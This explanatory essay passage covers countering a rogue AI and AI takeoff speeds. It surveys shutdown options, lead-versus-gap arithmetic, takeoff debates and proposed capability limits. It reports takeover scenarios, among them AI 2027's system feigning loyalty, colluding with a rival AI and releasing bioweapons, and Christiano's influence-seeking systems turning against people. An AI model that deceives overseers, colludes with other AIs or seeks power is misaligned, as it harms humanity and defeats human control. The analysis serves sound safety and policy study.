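Before people could act against an AI, they would have to know that an AI was responsible. RAND tested this in an exercise in which participants played top American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The AI in the scenario controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the exercise, says that establishing who was behind the attack became a central problem because other countries' responses would depend on it. A government that mistakenly blamed a foreign rival might start a war with that country instead of acting against the AI.

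If officials knew where the AI was running, the cheapest option would be to cut the power there. But staff would also have to turn off the generators, and some new data centres have their own gas power stations. A long power cut across a whole region would be deadly. When much of Texas lost electricity during a winter storm in February 2021, at least 246 people died, and the storm did tens of billions of dollars of damage.

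Governments could also bomb a data centre they could not enter. Bombing would disable the machines for months or years, but it might kill people nearby, and attacking a site in another country would be an act of war. Neither option would be enough if the AI had spread to thousands of places.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers that worst case. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. The table lists them alongside the more local measures.

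| Option | What it could do to the AI | Cost to people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power to known sites | Stop every copy there | A local or regional blackout | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| Bomb data centres | Destroy the computers | Deaths nearby and a risk of war | Hard to do worldwide |
| Shut down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and working together | Disruption of payments, emergency services, industry and armed forces | Surviving copies stay where they are |
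| Set off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics | Disable computers or the grid that feeds them | Long blackouts and possible nuclear retaliation | Nobody knows how much equipment would fail |
| Release AI that hunts the rogue AI | Delete copies or use up their computing power | A second AI that people might not control | May be weaker than its target |

No single switch can turn off the internet, because its traffic can take many routes and its networks belong to companies in many countries. Its most centralised part is the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run that system's main servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most requests might still work for about a day, because other computers keep copies of the records. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and not need the names, which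 exist mainly for people's convenience.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but much harder. Networks exchange traffic at over a thousand places, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Some private links and satellites would still work, and people would also have to organise the search for remaining copies of the AI without the internet.

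People could attack the AI by detonating nuclear warheads to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. To other nuclear powers, the attack would look exactly like a first strike. The AI's computers might also survive better than the attackers' own equipment, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. If the AI also had protected robots and stored copies of itself, it might recover sooner than the people who attacked it.

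Vermeer thinks defensive AI is relatively promising, although nobody has built it. One kind would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. People could give this second kind whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But people might have to restrict the defensive AI so much to keep it under control that it lost, and if they left it free enough to win, they might then have to stop it too.

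He concludes that none of the three would work reliably. He leaves out the measures most likely to work early, when the AI is still in a few known places, so his conclusion applies to a conflict that people have already allowed to go very badly. He also expects governments to do better if they prepare together. Many countries could then cut off their own data centres at the same time, which would do far less harm than one country trying to disable the whole world's electronics.

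How much harm each measure would do depends partly on what people have prepared. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and argues that the second kind calls for investment now to limit what an AI could attack. Some of that investment would also make a shutdown easier to order. A water company that can open its valves by hand is harder for an AI to hold hostage, and its customers will still have water if the government has to switch off the network.

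## How the pace of AI progress changes which advantage matters

Replacing automatic valves with ones that people can open by hand takes years, which people may not have if AI improves quickly. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years, though AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" only for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

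The pace of AI progress matters in a conflict mainly because it affects the gap between the strongest AI and everyone else, including people who use weaker AI to defend themselves. A system far ahead of all opposition could win by thinking better, but one only slightly ahead would also need allies, people who depended on it, or opponents who were slow to respond.

### From a lead to a gap

Suppose that the ability of the best AI systems doubles every *d* months, and that the leader is *L* months ahead. The leader is then more able than its nearest opponent by a factor of

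2^(*L*/*d*).

A six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every year, but 64 if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Ability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

The relevant lead may be longer than the lead between rival companies. If a company's newest model turned hostile, the company would have to fight it with models it still trusted. If those models were a year old, *L* would be 12, even if a rival company were only three months behind.

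The formula's main weakness is that "ability" has no agreed unit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete, which has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At that rate, a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long, instead of 1.8 times, but it isn't necessarily 2.8 times as dangerous.

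A 64-fold gap is six doublings, and chess ratings show how much the outcome depends on what each doubling adds. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 90%. If each doubling added 10 rating points, the leader would score only 59%, but if each added 200, it would score 99.9%. Nobody knows how many points a doubling would add in a conflict, and the number is probably different for hacking and for building factories.

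### Would one system pull far ahead?

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement might let a single project's AI leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought intelligence depended on more separate tools and pieces of knowledge than one project could produce. He expected projects to trade and copy them, so the whole field would advance together. He pointed out that farming and industry had each sped up economic growth enormously without letting one small group outgrow everyone else.

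If Yudkowsky is right, the gap could become so large that humanity's factories and armies would hardly matter. If Hanson is right, the strongest system would face others almost as strong, and its owners and rivals could still hold it to laws and contracts.

Progress since 2008 has given both Hanson and Yudkowsky some support. Several companies have built similar models by similar methods, as Hanson would expect. But models have learned to write, program and prove theorems through one general method, which fits poorly with his picture of many separately built tools. The most important part of the dispute is still open, because Yudkowsky expected the jump in capability to begin when AI took over the work of improving itself, and that hasn't happened yet.

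*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, says the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took Hanson's side in 2018. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic growth in history. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

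Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The slightly worse AI would already be valuable, so people would use it and the economy would start to change. Yudkowsky's side replies that a fairly small change in brains took our ancestors from stone tools to spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution never selected for skill at science, so the skill could arrive suddenly as a by-product, whereas developers try to make every model more useful than the last. His answer is convincing for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but less so for an ability such as planning a takeover, which nobody sells and a system might hide.

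Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what one measures. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima released over 3,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but the first atomic bombs cost so much that they delivered no more energy per dollar than TNT.

World output may therefore be a poor warning of military danger. Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at ordinary rates until AI killed everyone, and Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose control of the future before growth speeds up. World output also doesn't show how far one secret project is ahead of the others, because it measures the whole economy.

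In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the researcher Tom Davidson estimated a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's intellectual work to being able to do all of it, and a 10% chance that it would take less than three months. For AI research alone, he put the chance of its taking less than three years at 30%. He expected AI to automate AI research first, so it would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20% of the wider economy's intellectual work. People who watched only the economy would therefore have less warning than people who watched the AI companies.

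### If no system is far ahead

A slow takeoff could still end badly for people. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a world in which many AI systems help to run companies, armies and infrastructure. Some have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as doing so brings them more of it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. The failures make the crisis worse. More systems stop doing what people want, because they now gain more by seizing control than by co-operating, and eventually people can no longer recover.

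Christiano called this a correlated automation failure. It requires many systems to turn against people at about the same time, and people to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. It doesn't require any system to be much more intelligent than the others, or even a secret plan. The Hugging Face incident makes it easier to believe that many systems could turn at about the same time, because hundreds of copies of one model joined an attack within hours.

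A slow takeoff would give people time to practise shutdowns and to learn from small incidents. But it would also give hospitals, ministries and armies time to become dependent on AI, and companies time to build the robots that an AI side would eventually need. Governments that saw the balance of power moving against them might attack early. Slow progress therefore makes the outcome depend more on what people do with the extra time.

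Sotala's "major strategic advantage" also matters more in a slow takeoff, because close rivals can stop a system from ruling the world without stopping it from causing a catastrophe. If a certain level of ability is enough to design a devastating virus, every project that reaches that level can do it, even those well behind the leader. A slow takeoff could therefore produce many systems that can cause a catastrophe, even if none of them can take over the world.

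### Could a small lead be decisive anyway?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might gain enough power to take over the world even if the future is, as Christiano described it, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. He thought technology projects often had leads this long, and that there was at least a 30% chance that some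 project would gain a decisive advantage.

He also explained why no country had managed it before. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. An AI company would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years or months. The Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project.

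In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo said he had made a serious mistake by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the rival can gain 90 ideas in less than four months. The leader's lead in time has then shrunk by 90%, even though its lead in ideas is the same.

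How much the lead shrinks depends on who produces the ideas. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, the distance grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time between them becomes much shorter. The wind represents public research, which helps everyone.

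The formula 2^(*L*/*d*) shows what this correction changes. If public research speeds everyone up tenfold, *L* and *d* both shrink tenfold, and the gap stays the same. If the leader makes its own progress in secret, and its rivals speed up just as much by their own work, *L* stays the same while *d* shrinks, and the gap becomes enormous. A commenter asked whether the ability to win should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that a better model would probably work that way.

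So the correction doesn't rule out a decisive advantage in a slow takeoff, but it makes the leader's share of the world's research much more important. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, could take over a government by lobbying, without having to fight it.

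### When do early leads last?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models the same problem with two rival economies. One starts ahead in the quality of its AI, in how widely it uses AI, or in hardware. Imitation tends to close the gap in quality, and the gap in use closes as the leader runs out of new places to use AI. But wider use produces data that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow if

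learning × adoption > imitation × saturation.

Learning is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and adoption is how strongly better technology increases use. Imitation and saturation are the yearly rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. If these rates are 15% and 20%, their product is 0.03. With learning and adoption both at 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is larger, so the lead grows, but it takes about 26 years to double. With both at 0.5, the lead doubles in about two years.

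A lead can therefore last without any AI that improves itself. It can also last when hardware is scarce, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres that its rival can't afford. Self-improving AI is a third way to keep a lead. To estimate its effect, Sytsma supposes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for overall quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after rivals copy its work. The gap in quality would then double about every 16 months. If the leader kept half the extra speed, the gap would double about every eight months. The result depends heavily on this fraction, which is an assumption.

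In thousands of simulations, early leads either faded or grew into extreme dominance. The weaker economy did much better if it responded while the gap was small, but it could do little once AI had started improving itself.

In the model, AI systems do what their owners want, so it doesn't directly describe a conflict between AI and humanity. It is more useful for predicting what opposition a hostile system would face. If leads fade, a system that turned on its owners would face opponents with AI nearly as good. If leads grow, nobody outside the leading country could match its systems, so people in that country would have to stop them.

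### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, shows how a short lead could become a huge gap. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to develop the next. At the start of 2026, AI makes its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. This speedup reaches about 10 times by mid-2027 and 50 times that September.

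OpenBrain's Chinese rival is only about two months behind by then. But at 50 times the old pace, algorithms improve as much in two months as they used to in over eight years. If their efficiency had originally doubled each year, OpenBrain's algorithms would be about 320 times as efficient as its rival's. Ability depends on more than efficient algorithms, but the example shows why a lead of only two months might matter in a conflict.

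In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wins, but even after a very fast takeoff it uses its superior planning to gain human trust, an ally and time before it attacks. OpenBrain's system pretends to be loyal while the government comes to rely on it. It makes a deal with the Chinese system, and the two wait while people build them a robot economy. In 2030, they release biological weapons that kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down and replaces the system with ones it can understand better.

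In December 2025 the same forecasters published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier one had. Progress in 2026 was then faster than many people expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, judged in November that the measured acceleration was several months ahead of the original scenario.

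### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

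The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. This drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to standard tests than its competitors' are. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

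Doubling the pace of AI progress isn't enough to make a short lead overwhelming. If ability used to double every eight months and now doubles every four, a three-month lead makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as its rival, up from 1.3 times. For the same lead to make it 64 times as capable, ability would have to double every two weeks, eight times faster than now.

Greatly speeding up AI progress may be difficult. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimates that the pace of progress only doubled. Lines of code overstate productivity, and research also requires computing power and good decisions about which experiments to run. These slower parts limit how much research speeds up when coding gets faster.

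But AI is improving at the slower parts too. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025, and 64% in April 2026. Choosing only moments when researchers had made mistakes favours the models, so the results are better evidence that models are improving than that their judgement is superior. According to Axios, Clark said in May 2026 that there was an over 60% chance that an AI would handle the whole training of its successor before 2029.

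Outsiders may not see how large the gap has become. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only if one includes models Anthropic has not released. People judging by public models could reasonably conclude that one model was unusually good and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Companies also run their own models with far more computing power than most customers can afford. In a conflict, a hospital or a small country might have to defend itself with AI much weaker than the AI attacking it, even if the leading companies were nearly level.

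Even experts with inside access can disagree about whether AI has crossed an important line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Limiting the gap

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence could become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with the aims its makers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods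 improved and people became more capable.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company didn't. OpenAI does suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

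OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mainly the result of training a system to predict a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the system still is about what comes next, so lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 2 is about as uncertain as someone guessing the result of a coin toss.

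A measure like this changes smoothly, and developers can use it to forecast a model's strength before they finish training it. Ordinary tests are less useful when models reach the top scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects that AI-driven research might bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, which gives him reason to want such a measure soon.

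In December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that loss is not enough as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores much higher on an index of capability that Anthropic uses, at 142.5 compared with 127 for GPT-4o.

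Kaplan also thinks that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers potentially more dangerous. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the text a model has to predict. Two developers' figures are comparable only if they test on the same text, but text that everyone knows about can end up in the training data.

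Even a perfect measure would cover only the AI's side of the comparison. OpenAI wants to limit AI relative to people, but no score comparable to a model's loss measures how well people could monitor an AI system or defeat it in a conflict. A test of whether human inspectors, using AI tools they trust, can detect a model's attempts to deceive them would come closer to measuring what the limit is meant to protect.

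If the limits worked, they would also narrow the gap between AI companies. A company with a three-month lead that stopped at a limit would lose that lead in about three months, as its rivals reached the same level. That would make it harder for one system to overpower everyone by thinking better, but it would leave many systems of similar ability, which is the situation Christiano warned about. Companies would still need to prevent those systems from acting together, and customers would still need to be able to manage without the systems.

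A company that secretly continued past the limit would gain an especially large advantage, because everyone else would have stopped there. "AI 2040", a later policy plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, addresses this problem. According to Lawfare, it describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence by being extremely open with each other about their AI research. Such openness would make it harder to build a secret lead, but each country would have to show its main rival work it now guards closely.
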